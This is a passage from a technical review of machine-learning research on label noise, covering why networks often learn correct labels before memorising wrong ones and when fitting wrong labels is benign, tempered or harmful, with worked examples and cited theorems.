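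These clusters are diffuse, so the delay is much shorter than in tight ones. The network learns the signal from every example but learns each noise patch from only the one example that contains it. The theorem assumes that the signal is just strong enough for the two to be learned at comparable rates, so the signal is learned only moderately faster. In the paper's simulation with 100 examples, a linear model would learn the signal about 21 times faster than the individual noise patches, compared with 991 times in the cat example. The two stages were still clear. Accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their wrong labels, first fell to zero and then rose.

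The paper also proves that the later stage does harm, leaving a test error of at least half the smaller of the two classes' noise rates. This result depends on an unusual choice of test data, in which each input contains a noise patch from the training set with some fresh noise added. A test input can therefore closely resemble a mislabelled training example. In the cat example, the model misclassifies the new picture with a kernel value of 0.995 for the same reason.

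The proof covers only random label noise and two-layer networks. But the paper also reports training a much deeper network, a standard type called VGG, on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and cars with 20% of the labels flipped. The network's accuracy on the wrong labels first fell and then climbed to 100%, and its test accuracy stayed below that of the same network trained on clean labels.

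## Whether correct labels are learned before wrong ones

The proof that networks learn correct labels first in tight clusters relies on wrong labels being hard to fit. Wrong labels are easy to fit in diffuse clusters, so if networks still learn the correct ones first there, it must be for another reason. Experiments on photographs usually show this order, and Liu and colleagues proved it for a linear classifier on two diffuse clusters. On some tasks, however, networks fit the wrong labels first.

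### Early evidence from images

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn real and random data. They trained a network on MNIST 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data with new starting weights and a new order of examples. The network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. A network that memorised its examples one by one would not be expected to get the same ones right each time. When random pixels replaced the images, some examples were still classified correctly more often than others, but only by as much as chance would produce. Real images with random labels fell in between, so the networks found some shared patterns even there.

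The team then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the rest.

They also estimated how complicated the network's predictions were. For each held-out image, they searched for a change of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, that would alter the predicted class. Images with such a change became much more common as the network went on to fit the random labels. This suggests that its decision boundaries were simple at first and later wound between individual examples. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made random labels harder to memorise, with little loss of accuracy on real data.

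So these networks learned something general before they had fitted every label. But Arpit and colleagues did not track correctly labelled and mislabelled training examples separately, so their curves are only indirect evidence about which group the networks learned first. The shared patterns could come from a simple rule instead of clusters.

### Why the correct majority leads at first

Liu and colleagues tracked correctly and wrongly labelled examples separately. Their model has two clusters centred at v and −v, where v is a p-dimensional unit vector, and each coordinate of an input has random noise with standard deviation σ. They redraw a fraction Δ of the labels at random, so the noise rate is Δ/2.

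A linear classifier with weights θ gives each input x the score s = θ·x. It learns by full-batch gradient descent, which uses all n examples at every step. The loss is cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to an example's label. With labels y of +1 and −1, each step adds to θ a multiple of

Σ y·x / (1 + e^(y·s)).

The fraction 1/(1 + e^(y·s)) is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the opposite label. It determines how much each example changes the weights.

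Suppose 20 of 100 examples have the wrong label. At the start, all scores are near zero, so every example pulls with a force of 0.5. Along v, the 80 correctly labelled examples pull one way with a total force of 40, and the 20 mislabelled ones pull the other way with a total force of 10. The classifier therefore moves towards the correct answer for both groups.

As the classifier improves, the correctly labelled examples pull less and the mislabelled ones pull more. Once it gives every example's true class a probability of 0.8, each correctly labelled example pulls with a force of 0.2 and each mislabelled one with 0.8. Each group then has a total force of 16, so the two cancel along v. They do not cancel in other directions, because each input also has its own random part, nearly at right angles to those of the other inputs. In those directions each mislabelled example pulls four times as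 hard as a correctly labelled one, and the classifier starts to memorise the wrong labels.

The theorem describes training up to the first step at which θ·v reaches 0.1. Until then, every step has a cosine of at least 1/6 with v, whereas a random direction in many dimensions would have a cosine near zero. Meanwhile, the share of mislabelled examples that the classifier assigns to their true class rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label.

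The conditions are narrow, because the wrong labels must be random and the number of dimensions must lie between (1 − Δ/2)n and n, where n is the number of examples and Δ/2 is the fraction with wrong labels. With 1,000 examples and 20% of labels wrong, that means between 800 and 1,000 dimensions. The lower limit guarantees that a linear classifier can fit all the labels. It rises as the fraction of wrong labels falls, which is odd because fewer wrong labels should be easier to fit. The limit therefore probably reflects the counting argument in the proof.

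The proof of the 99.99% figure also requires the noise σ to be below about one millionth in this example, once a minor error in the choice of a constant is corrected. Clusters with so little noise are diffuse only in trillions of dimensions. A sharper proof could probably allow more noise, and a simulation by Liu and colleagues shows the same two phases.

The theorem does not establish how long the useful phase lasts, or how well the classifier predicts new examples after it has memorised the wrong labels. Liu and colleagues describe the pull of the correct examples as vanishing, but they prove only that, on a scale where the average squared pull of both groups starts near 1, it falls by at least 0.05 for correct examples and rises by at least 0.05 for wrong ones. The later stage, in which wrong labels take over, follows from the argument about forces and from the fact that the classifier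 eventually fits everything.

### Using the early phase to resist wrong labels

The same sequence appears in a deep network. Liu and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after redrawing 40% of the labels at random from all ten classes, which would make about 36% of all labels wrong. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later it predicted the wrong labels it had been given.

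Their method, early-learning regularisation, tries to preserve the early predictions. For each training image, it keeps a running average t of the probabilities p that the network has given to the classes. It then adds to the loss on each image the term

λ · log(1 − p·t),

where λ sets the strength. This term falls as p and t agree more closely, so it rewards the network for keeping to its earlier predictions.

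Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat", both now and in its running average. Ordinary training pushes the cat score up with a force of 0.1 if the picture is labelled "cat", and down with a force of 0.9 if it is labelled "dog". With λ = 2, the extra term adds an upward force of 0.8 in both cases, so the net force is 0.9 upward for the correct label and only 0.1 downward for the wrong one. The network therefore keeps learning from correctly labelled examples and is little affected by mislabelled ones.

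| Data | Labels redrawn | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 18.1% | 29.8% |

These gains are good evidence that the network's early predictions contain information about the true labels that ordinary training later destroys. The gain was smaller on Clothing1M, a collection of a million photographs from shopping websites, where an estimated 38.5% of labels are wrong. Accuracy there rose from 69.1% to 72.9%. But the extra term also preserves early predictions that are wrong, as they would be in a cluster where most labels are wrong.

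### A task where wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. They used the numbers 0 to 112, so 7 + 110 = 4. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the 12,769 possible sums, after replacing a chosen fraction of the answers with random wrong ones. They encoded each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs don't show that 7 is close to 8. They trained with full batches for up to 200,000 steps.

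In the first steps of training, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones. The difference was modest, but it appeared with all four optimisers that Liu and Lu tried, including ordinary gradient descent. It also appeared both in networks too small to fit all the answers and in networks large enough to do so. It was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

To explain this, they calculate how fast a training step reduces the loss on each group. Let g_c be the sum of the gradients of all N_c correctly labelled examples, and g_n the same for the N_n mislabelled ones. The loss per example then falls at rates proportional to

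g_c · (g_c + g_n) / N_c for correct labels, and g_n · (g_c + g_n) / N_n for wrong ones.

At the start of training, the gradients from correct and wrong labels partly opposed each other, but the network still made progress on both, and it progressed faster on the wrong ones. Liu and Lu attribute this difference to the small number of wrong labels, which gives each one a larger share of the progress.

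Group size can't be the whole reason. In the example with eight correctly labelled cats and two mislabelled ones, the mislabelled pictures are also the smaller group. If all ten gradients have length 1 and lie along one shared direction, then g_c = 8 and g_n = −2. The rates are 8 × 6/8 = 6 for the correct labels and −2 × 6/2 = −6 for the wrong ones, so the loss on the wrong labels rises at first. The difference in modular arithmetic is that the correct examples do not support one another in this way.

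This may be because similar sums have different correct answers. For 3 + 5 = 8, every other sum that begins with 3 or ends with 5 has a different correct answer, so the most similar training examples can share the answer 8 only if they are mislabelled. If 3 + 5 is instead given the wrong answer 20, it shares that answer with 3 + 17 and 15 + 5, which are correctly labelled 20. Similar examples can therefore help the network learn a wrong answer while giving almost no help with a correct one. This would also explain why the gap is larger at low noise, when more of the similar sums have their correct answers. The first premise of the cluster explanation fails here, since similar inputs have different true labels.

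### Does the reversal extend to images and small batches?

Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST, using a three-layer network and full batches.

| Wrong labels | Step | Accuracy on correct labels | Agreement with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% |

The network could have produced these numbers without fitting any wrong labels. After the first step, it gave only about 2.9% of correctly labelled images their true class, which is worse than guessing. If it did equally badly on the mislabelled images, it gave about 97.1% of them a wrong class. Each wrong label was chosen at random from the nine wrong classes, so the prediction would match it by chance 97.1/9 = 10.8% of the time. The same calculation gives 6.0% and 5.8% for the second step, again close to the reported figures.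 The MNIST result is therefore weak evidence for a general reversal. Chance cannot explain the modular arithmetic result, because a random guess matches a given answer less than 1% of the time and the networks went on to fit the wrong answers completely.

Liu and Lu argue that small batches should weaken or remove the effect. A full batch contains every wrong label, so each step pushes the network towards the same wrong answers. Small batches contain different wrong labels each time, and a step that helps the network memorise one set generally does not help with the next. This is plausible, but when the learning rate is low, the small-batch steps in one pass through the data add up to nearly the same change as one full-batch step, so batch size alone should make little difference to the order of learning. Full batches also do not guarantee a reversal. The theorem of Liu and colleagues and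 the two-stage proof in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* both assume full-batch training, and in both the network learns the true labels first.

### A rule underneath the memorised answers

The networks trained on modular arithmetic quickly fitted all their training answers, but their accuracy on new sums rose only much later, a delay known as grokking. Stopping early would have been a mistake here, because the networks memorised their training answers before they learned to add.

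When 80% of the training answers were wrong, a network predicted the answers to new sums poorly, but Liu and Lu found the rule for modular addition in its weights. Each hidden neuron has 113 weights for the first number, 113 for the second and 113 for the possible answers. In networks that have learned modular addition, each set of weights forms a wave. In a known exact solution for neurons that square their input, all three waves have the same frequency, and the answer wave's shift equals the sum of the other two shifts. Together, many such neurons give the correct answer the highest score.

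Liu and Lu found the strongest frequency in each neuron's answer weights, kept that frequency in all three sets of weights and deleted everything else. The filtered network answered nearly all new sums correctly. The deleted part, tested as a separate network, mostly retained the memorised wrong answers. The filter could not have supplied the rule by itself, because the answers depend on how the waves line up, which the network had to learn from the data. The data still favour the true rule even at 80% noise, because the correct answer to a sum is 28 times as likely to appear as any particular wrong one.

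They repeated the test on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer. Its agreement with the wrong training answers fell from 100% to 36.8%, and its accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. Removing whole neurons from the simpler networks helped much less than filtering frequencies, which suggests that the same neurons hold both the rule and the memorised answers. The filter also requires knowing the form of the rule in advance, and nobody has a comparable description of how to recognise a cat in a photograph.

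### What the usual order depends on

Correct labels come first when learning them on some examples also helps the network find the true labels of others. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, make this an explicit condition. They study language models that attempt maths problems repeatedly and receive a reward when their answer matches the label. Their theorem assumes that the true answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. It also assumes that a step towards the true answer on a correctly labelled problem raises the probability of the true answer on a mislabelled one by at least some amount γ. The true answer then gains ground on the mislabelled problems as long as the noise rate is below

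γG_c / (γG_c + G_n),

where G_c and G_n measure how strongly correct and wrong labels affect training. If the two are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. If γ is close to zero, almost any noise is too much.

In their experiment, half the labels were wrong. The model's accuracy, measured against the true answers, first rose at a similar rate on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and fell behind on the mislabelled ones only later. Another reason this setting favours the usual order, with correct labels learned before wrong ones, is that the model can earn a reward from a wrong label only if it happens to produce that answer.

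Results for ordinary addition also differ from those for modular addition. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on four-digit sums, some with wrong answers. By training step 4,000, the models gave the true answer to nearly all the mislabelled training sums, and they memorised the wrong answers only later. One likely reason is that the same procedure for adding digits applies to many different sums, whereas the modular networks received each number as a separate symbol. The models and training methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

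Even when examples support one another, the network has to learn their shared pattern faster than the details of individual examples. This does not happen in the XOR model of Xu and colleagues, where a single training step fits every label, so there is no early phase in which the network has fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones.

Pretraining can change how quickly a network learns correct and wrong labels, though not always in the same direction. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found that BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, resisted wrong labels for a long period. A pretrained image network began to memorise wrong labels on CIFAR-10 immediately.

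The usual order also depends on the wrong labels having no pattern. *NoiseBench* (2024) tested this on a task in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. Models began memorising real errors at once, but memorised simulated errors, which depended only on the class, after a delay. Annotators tend to repeat their mistakes on similar examples, and a model can learn a repeated mistake the same way it learns a correct pattern.

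Jiang, Huang and colleagues (*Beyond Synthetic Noise*, 2019) found a similar contrast in images when they compared random label errors with errors from web searches, at noise rates up to 80%. With random errors, accuracy on clean test images peaked and then dropped, and the drop was larger at higher noise rates. With web errors the drop was much smaller, and on a dataset of 196 car models it nearly disappeared. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn general patterns first when the errors come from the web. But a small drop could also mean that memorising these errors did little harm, since the networks ended up more accurate with web errors than with random ones. Many of the mislabelled web images also belonged to none of the dataset's classes, so they had no correct label for the network to learn first.

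## How a network can fit wrong labels in diffuse clusters and still predict well

When a network trains until it fits every label, the cluster explanation depends on its fourth premise, that fitting the wrong labels changes little elsewhere. This premise can easily fail in tight clusters but can hold in diffuse ones, where a network can use the random variation specific to an input to fit its wrong label without disturbing other predictions. Several groups have proved this, but their proofs assume far more dimensions than real datasets seem to have.

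### One hundred points in a million dimensions

Take the diffuse clusters described earlier, with centres at μ and −μ, 1,000,000 coordinates and ‖μ‖² = 1,000. Suppose the training set has 100 points and ten of them have the wrong label. A very simple classifier multiplies each input by its label, +1 or −1, and adds up the results:

w = Σ yᵢxᵢ.

It then labels any input x by the sign of w·x. Gradient descent on a linear classifier that starts at zero reaches a multiple of this w in one step, because all examples count equally in the first gradient.

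Each correctly labelled point adds μ to the sum and each mislabelled one subtracts it, so w is 80μ plus the random parts of all 100 points. The table breaks down the score w·x. Positive numbers favour the given label for a training point and the true label for a new one.

| Point | Its own term | Signal from the other points | Typical random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training point, correct label | 1,001,000 | 79,000 | 10,000 | about 1,080,000 |
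| Training point, wrong label | 1,001,000 | −81,000 | 10,000 | about 920,000 |
| New point | none | 80,000 | 10,000 | about 80,000 |

A training point's own term is its squared length, which is more than ten times the signal from all the other points. The classifier therefore fits every label, including the ten wrong ones. A new point has no term of its own, so only the signal and the random error remain. The signal is about eight times the standard deviation of the error, so the classifier gets fewer than one new point in a trillion wrong.

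Each wrong label subtracts about 1,000 from a new point's score when it should have added 1,000. One mislabelled point would outweigh all the others only if its cosine similarity with the new point reached about 0.08, and cosines between inputs in this example are rarely above 0.005. The classifier is wrong in a region around each mislabelled point, but new points almost never fall there.

The classifier also has almost no early phase in which it has learned the clusters but not the wrong labels. With n examples in p dimensions, gradient descent fits the shared pattern at a rate proportional to p + n‖μ‖² = 1,100,000 and the details of individual points at a rate proportional to p = 1,000,000. It therefore fits the shared pattern only 1.1 times as fast as the details, compared with 991 times as fast in the tight cluster of ten cats.

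### From a sum to a trained network

Frei and colleagues proved that neural networks can behave in the same way. Their network has one hidden layer of any width and uses a smoothed "leaky" ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs where ordinary ReLU is flat. Full-batch gradient descent trains the hidden weights on the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. For a noise rate η and a small failure probability δ, the theorem requires:

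- **Dimension:** p is at least C·n‖μ‖² and at least C·n² log(n/δ).
- **Signal:** ‖μ‖² is at least C·log(n/δ).
- **Noise:** η is at most 1/C.
- **Training:** the steps are very small, and the starting weights are smaller still.

C is a large constant that the proof does not compute. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the network eventually fits every training label, and the chance that it fails to predict the label of a new example is at most

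η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)).

The first term appears because the new examples have noisy labels too. If error is measured against the true labels, only the second term remains. In the 100-point example, n‖μ‖⁴/p is 100, so that error is tiny unless C is large. When labels flip at random, no method can do better, except by improving the constant in the exponent.

The difficult part of the proof is showing that the mislabelled examples never dominate training. As in the model of Liu and colleagues, an example's pull on the weights shrinks as the network fits it, so mislabelled examples could pull hard enough to cancel the correct majority. Frei and colleagues prove that in their model the strongest pull is never more than R times the weakest, where R is a fixed number.

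This works because the examples are nearly at right angles. A training step changes an example's score mainly through that example's own term, which is of order p, while the terms from other examples are much smaller. An example with a strong pull therefore raises its own score quickly, which weakens its pull. If no pull exceeds R times another, the correctly labelled examples are guaranteed to outweigh the wrongly labelled ones along μ when the noise rate η is below 1/(1 + R). The proof gives an R of at least 16, so this argument covers noise rates of at most about 6%.

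The 100-point example, with 10% noise, is just outside that range, but its true ratio is far smaller. A linear classifier trained for a very long time ends up with the widest possible margin. In this example, it gives each mislabelled point only about 16% more weight than a correctly labelled one, so the proof is much more conservative than necessary.

### Weaker assumptions

In *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training*, Xu and Gu (2023) extended the theorem to ordinary ReLU networks. This is harder because a ReLU neuron that is off for every example stops learning, so they had to show that enough neurons stay on. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they require ‖μ‖ to be at least a constant multiple of (p/n)^¼, and below that level no learning method could predict well. For 100 points in a million dimensions, the limit is ‖μ‖² = 100, a tenth of the value in the example.

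*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* shows that, for linear classifiers, only the angles between inputs matter, whereas earlier proofs had assumed that the inputs have similar lengths. It also covers stronger signals and the heavier-tailed inputs mentioned earlier. However, the result requires a higher dimension, which has to grow at least as fast as n³.

Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, adds the constant that most classifiers include in their score. For random parts that vary equally in all directions, the error in excess of η is at most a constant times

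ηn/p + 1/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴).

The term ηn/p does not depend on the signal, so this bound becomes small only if there are many more dimensions than examples, however far apart the clusters are.

Adding a constant to the score is like giving every input the same extra coordinate, which makes all the inputs slightly more similar. When the random parts vary more in some directions than in others, Kondo's proof needs extra dimensions, in proportion to 1/η. It makes little sense that learning itself would need more dimensions as wrong labels become rarer, and Kondo acknowledges that factors like this may come from the method of proof.

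### When the network learns the clusters last

In the two-cluster model, a network can learn both the clusters and the wrong labels in one step of training. In the XOR arrangement, each class has two clusters with opposite centres. Two results show that a network trained on this arrangement can learn either the clusters or the wrong labels first.

*Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) studies XOR clusters with a strong signal. The centres have length 1, and an input typically lies no more than 1/C from its centre, so these clusters are tight. At the start, a typical neuron happens to respond slightly more to one of the four centres than to the others. The first gradient step is deliberately large and makes this difference much bigger. During the following steps, the neuron's weights grow and it stops responding to the centres of the other class.

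After a small number of steps that does not depend on n, the network gives every training example its true label, including the mislabelled ones. Its error on new examples is at most η plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. In the team's example, which has 5,000 points in two dimensions with 15% mislabelled, the trained network draws a simple boundary between the four clusters and fits none of the wrong labels. The theorem covers only this early stage, not what would happen if training continued until the network fitted the wrong labels too.

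Xu and colleagues study extremely diffuse clusters, in which an input's random part is at least n times as long as its cluster's centre. After one training step, their ReLU network computes almost the same function as the classifier in the 100-point example, which sums all the inputs, each multiplied by its label. This is because about half the neurons have positive output weights and half negative, and their responses add up to a linear function. This function fits every training label, but like any linear rule on XOR clusters, it gets about half of new examples wrong.

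Training continues to change the network because the logistic loss never reaches zero, and all examples still influence the updates almost equally. Neurons with positive output weights gradually turn towards μ₁ or −μ₁, and those with negative output weights towards μ₂ or −μ₂. After enough steps, the network predicts new examples almost perfectly while still fitting every wrong label. Xu and colleagues found the same sequence in 100 simulated runs, and smaller steps only slowed it down.

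This contradicts the third premise as a general claim about gradient descent. The data consist of clusters and most labels in each cluster are correct, yet the network fits all the wrong labels before it learns anything useful about the clusters. Stopping training when the network first fits the training labels would be the worst choice. The final network predicts well by using the clusters, so the cluster explanation still holds here without the third premise, but it depends entirely on the fourth.

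But the conditions are extreme, because the number of dimensions has to grow slightly faster than n⁵. For 100 examples, that means at least 11 billion dimensions, even with the unknown constant set to 1. The guarantee also ends after √n steps, or ten steps for 100 examples. The delay is short too, because the number of steps before good predictions begin barely increases with n. The result proves that the order can reverse, but it doesn't establish that image networks usually learn this way.

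### Signals that are too weak or too strong

The 100-point example also shows how benign overfitting fails. Only the signal strength changes in the next table, which still has 100 points, a million dimensions and ten wrong labels.

| ‖μ‖² | Fits the wrong labels? | Error on new points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 47% |
| 100 | Yes | 21% |
| 1,000 | Yes | almost 0% |
| 20,000 | No | almost 0% |

The classifier can fit wrong labels and still predict well only when ‖μ‖² is well above √(p/n), here 100, and below about p/n, here 10,000. When the signal is too weak, each point's own term still fits its label, but the random error on new points is larger than the signal. When the signal is too strong, the correctly labelled majority outweighs each mislabelled point's own term, so the classifier gives those points their true labels.

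*Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, by George, Murray and colleagues, proves that networks have the same three outcomes. The inputs all have length 1, and γ is the share of the squared length that comes from the signal. In the 100-point example, γ is about 0.001. The thresholds for γ ignore constants, and d is the number of dimensions. Below 1/√(nd), the network overfits harmfully, with an error of at least one in eight. Between √((log n)/d) and 1/n, it fits every label and predicts well. Above 1/n, it never fits the wrong labels, however long it trains, if there are few enough of them. The theorems do not cover the gap between 1/√(nd) and √((log n)/d). The theorem of Frei and colleagues, for a different loss and activation function, suggests that overfitting is benign in most of this gap.

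With the hinge loss, an example stops affecting training once the network fits it by a sufficient margin, so the argument about balanced pulls no longer works. George and colleagues instead count how often correctly and wrongly labelled examples change each neuron. They find that the correctly labelled examples come close to zero loss first. The network then either fits the mislabelled examples or outputs zero on them. This is early learning in a diffuse model, but here it depends on the hinge loss dropping examples that the network has already fitted.

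The harmful result also holds when every label is correct. A classifier that used only the signal direction would make no mistakes in this model, but training fits the random parts instead. So wrong labels are not necessarily the cause of poor predictions when the signal is weak.

Experiments on transformers point to a similar dependence on the signal. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), a model receives labelled examples in its input and must classify another, the query. The model could fit wrong labels and still predict well in nearly every setting when only the examples had them. When the query labels were noisy too, adding dimensions without strengthening the signal could make its predictions collapse.

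### Fewer dimensions

Near-orthogonality requires p to grow at least as fast as n² log n. Karhadkar, George and colleagues, in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, argue that this severely limits what the theorems can explain in practice. They reduce the requirement to a constant multiple of n. Their proof shows that gradient descent on the hinge loss finds a network whose weights are not much larger than those of the best linear classifier, instead of following each example through training. A network with such small weights has to use the signal, because fitting every label from the random parts alone would take larger weights.

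If k labels are wrong and the signal's share γ is at least of order 1/k, the error is at most

exp(−c·d/k)

for some constant c. They also prove that the error really is about this large, apart from the value of c, once k is big enough. This matters because of how k grows. If 5% of labels are wrong and there are ten dimensions per example, then d/k is 200 for any number of examples, and the error stays at a fixed level above zero. That level may be very low, but for the error to vanish as the dataset grows, the dimension still has to grow faster than the number of wrong labels. If γ is below about 1/d, so that the signal is no stronger than the noise in a single coordinate, the error is at least one in eight.

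### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In practice, people collect more images without adding pixels to each one. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore ask what happens when the dimension stays fixed and n grows without limit. They distinguish three outcomes for a classifier with K classes:

- **Benign:** the error approaches the lowest achievable.
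- **Tempered:** the error settles at a level between the lowest achievable and random guessing.
- **Catastrophic:** the error approaches 1 − 1/K, which is no better than guessing.

Interpolation on a line gives a simple example of tempered overfitting. Suppose the two classes are labelled +1 and −1, and a function joins neighbouring training points with straight segments. A mislabelled point between two correctly labelled ones gives the function the wrong sign over half of the gap on each side. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 10% of the line ends up in the wrong class. More data makes each wrong stretch shorter but adds more of them, so the total stays the same.

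Copying the label of the nearest neighbour is tempered for the same reason. Mallinar and colleagues show that so are many kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, as in the ten-cat model. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall off as a power i^(−α), the excess squared error tends to α − 1 times the noise variance. For two common kernels, including one that describes very wide ReLU networks, this excess shrinks as 1/d, where d is the dimension, but does not disappear. The Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall much faster, is catastrophic. Based on experiments, the team classifies deep networks as tempered when they train to interpolation and as benign when they stop early.

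Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove a more general result for fixed dimensions. They measure smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which combines the size of a function with the size of its derivatives. Within a certain range of smoothness, if a function fits every noisy label and its norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, its excess error stays above a fixed positive number, however many examples there are.

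The proof uses the same reasoning as the example on the line. A smooth function that fits a wrong label cannot return to the right value immediately, so it is wrong in a small neighbourhood of that point. As the points get closer together, these neighbourhoods shrink but still fill a constant share of the space. In the diffuse model, the corresponding neighbourhoods are practically empty. The theorem is about functions, not networks, so it applies to a network only if training produces a function that is nearly as smooth as possible.

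Tempered overfitting also weakens the fourth premise but does not refute it. A network can fit every wrong label and still predict far better than chance, though its error rises steadily with the share of wrong labels, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and Bengio's team.

### Flipping labels on purpose

If a network overfits by memorising details of individual examples, one remedy is to make those details unreliable. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) start with correct labels and flip each one with a small probability at every training step. The flips are chosen afresh at each step, so no example has a permanently wrong label.

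Their inputs have a signal patch and a noise patch, as in the two-stage proof described earlier, and their network uses squared ReLU. They assume that the signal is weak and that the number of dimensions, d, is at least of order n². Then ordinary gradient descent fits the training data almost perfectly but misclassifies at least 24% of new examples. With random flips, the training loss never becomes small, yet the error on new examples is at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²), where C here is a fixed positive constant.

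A noise patch occurs in only one example, so each flip of that example's label undoes part of what the network has memorised about the patch, and the memorisation stops growing. The signal occurs in every example, and most labels are right at any step, so the flips slow its growth and lengthen training but don't stop the network from learning it. Rolnick's team similarly explained robustness to wrong labels by saying that their effects cancel across many examples, but here the effects also cancel over time.

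The result for ordinary gradient descent also shows how much benign overfitting depends on the network. It applies when n‖μ‖² is well below the squared length of the noise. In the 100-point example the ratio of these quantities is 0.1, so the signal is weak by this measure, although a simple sum of the inputs predicts almost perfectly. The difference comes from the squared ReLU, which makes a neuron's response to a pattern grow in proportion to its current strength, so the faster-growing pattern comes to dominate. Here the noise patches grow faster, and the network fits the training data before it has learned the signal.

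Huang and colleagues also trained a deep network on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Random flips improved test accuracy at every noise level, with larger gains on noisier images. This suggests the benefit extends beyond the model, but the experiment does not show that the network stopped memorising for the reason given in the proof.

### How nearly orthogonal are real data?

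A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, whereas n² log n is about 27 billion for the 50,000 training images. Even if the unknown constant in the theorem were 1, 3,072 dimensions would be enough for only about 30 images. CIFAR-10 also fails the milder condition of Karhadkar's team, which requires the dimension to exceed a multiple of the number of examples.

The number of pixels overstates the useful dimension, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. *Universality of Benign Overfitting* replaces the dimension with a measure of how evenly the variation is spread. This measure is √3,072, or about 55, for 3,072 unrelated coordinates that vary equally. It would be only 2 if half of all the variation lay in one direction, such as overall brightness.

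Adding more measurements does not reliably help either. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (Liu and Xia, 2026) compares linear classifiers trained on either of two related sets of measurements with one trained on both. Overfitting can be benign for each set separately but harmful for the combination, or the reverse. A new set of measurements can strengthen the part of the signal that survives interpolation, but it can also add random error.

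Learned features match the theorems' assumptions even less closely, because members of the same class often have very similar features. This similarity supports the first premise but makes the fourth harder to defend, since fitting a wrong label through such features would change the scores of many images. A network could still fit the label through its earlier layers, where images of the same class differ more.

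In a deep network, the important property is how close the Jacobian's rows are to orthogonal. In the 100-point example, all the singular values are within about 10% of one another. In the CIFAR-10 network that Li and colleagues measured, only 10 to 20 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest, so the rows for its examples were far from orthogonal.

Benign overfitting is still possible, because near-orthogonality is sufficient for it but not necessary. A network could use a few strong directions to separate the true classes and many weak ones to fit the wrong labels. This is harmless only if the weak directions are numerous and similar in strength. Mallinar and colleagues show that, for kernels, power-law decay of the eigenvalues is enough to make overfitting tempered rather than benign. Frei and colleagues leave open whether a network can overfit benignly when there are more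 training examples than input dimensions but the network has enough weights to fit them all. Every network that interpolates CIFAR-10 is in this situation.

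## What trained networks do with mislabelled examples

The theorems on benign overfitting assume far more dimensions than real image collections have, so experiments are needed to find out whether fitting a wrong label changes an ordinary network's predictions only very close to that example. The results conflict. Some large networks fit every random label without getting worse on new images, while others repeat the wrong labels on new images at nearly the rate they occurred in training.

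### Random labels on cars, cats and dogs

Throughout training, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová measured the networks' error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and the share of the 1,400 car images whose random labels the networks had not yet fitted. They used convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, two residual networks (deep networks with shortcuts that skip some layers), and a network in which only the last layer learned. The number of trainable weights was about 1, 10 or 100 times the number of training images. The networks trained for 1,500 passes through the data, except those in which only the last layer learned. Each curve is an average of about 30 runs.

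Test error fell to a minimum and then rose as the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower networks fitted more of the random labels. The larger, deeper networks showed essentially no such rise and reached their lowest test error after fitting every car. The same happened with a more typical training recipe, which used cross-entropy, randomly cropped and flipped images, and a falling learning rate. Five architectures with about 2.7 million weights each reached a steady test error and stayed there, in most cases for 2,000 passes.

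The random labels may have done harm even though the test error stayed steady. While a network memorises them, it also keeps learning from the correctly labelled images, and this gain could hide a loss. Measuring the harm directly would require training a second network on the same cats and dogs without the cars. The team varied the share of random labels from 0 to 80% but kept the total number of images fixed, so more random labels also meant fewer correct ones.

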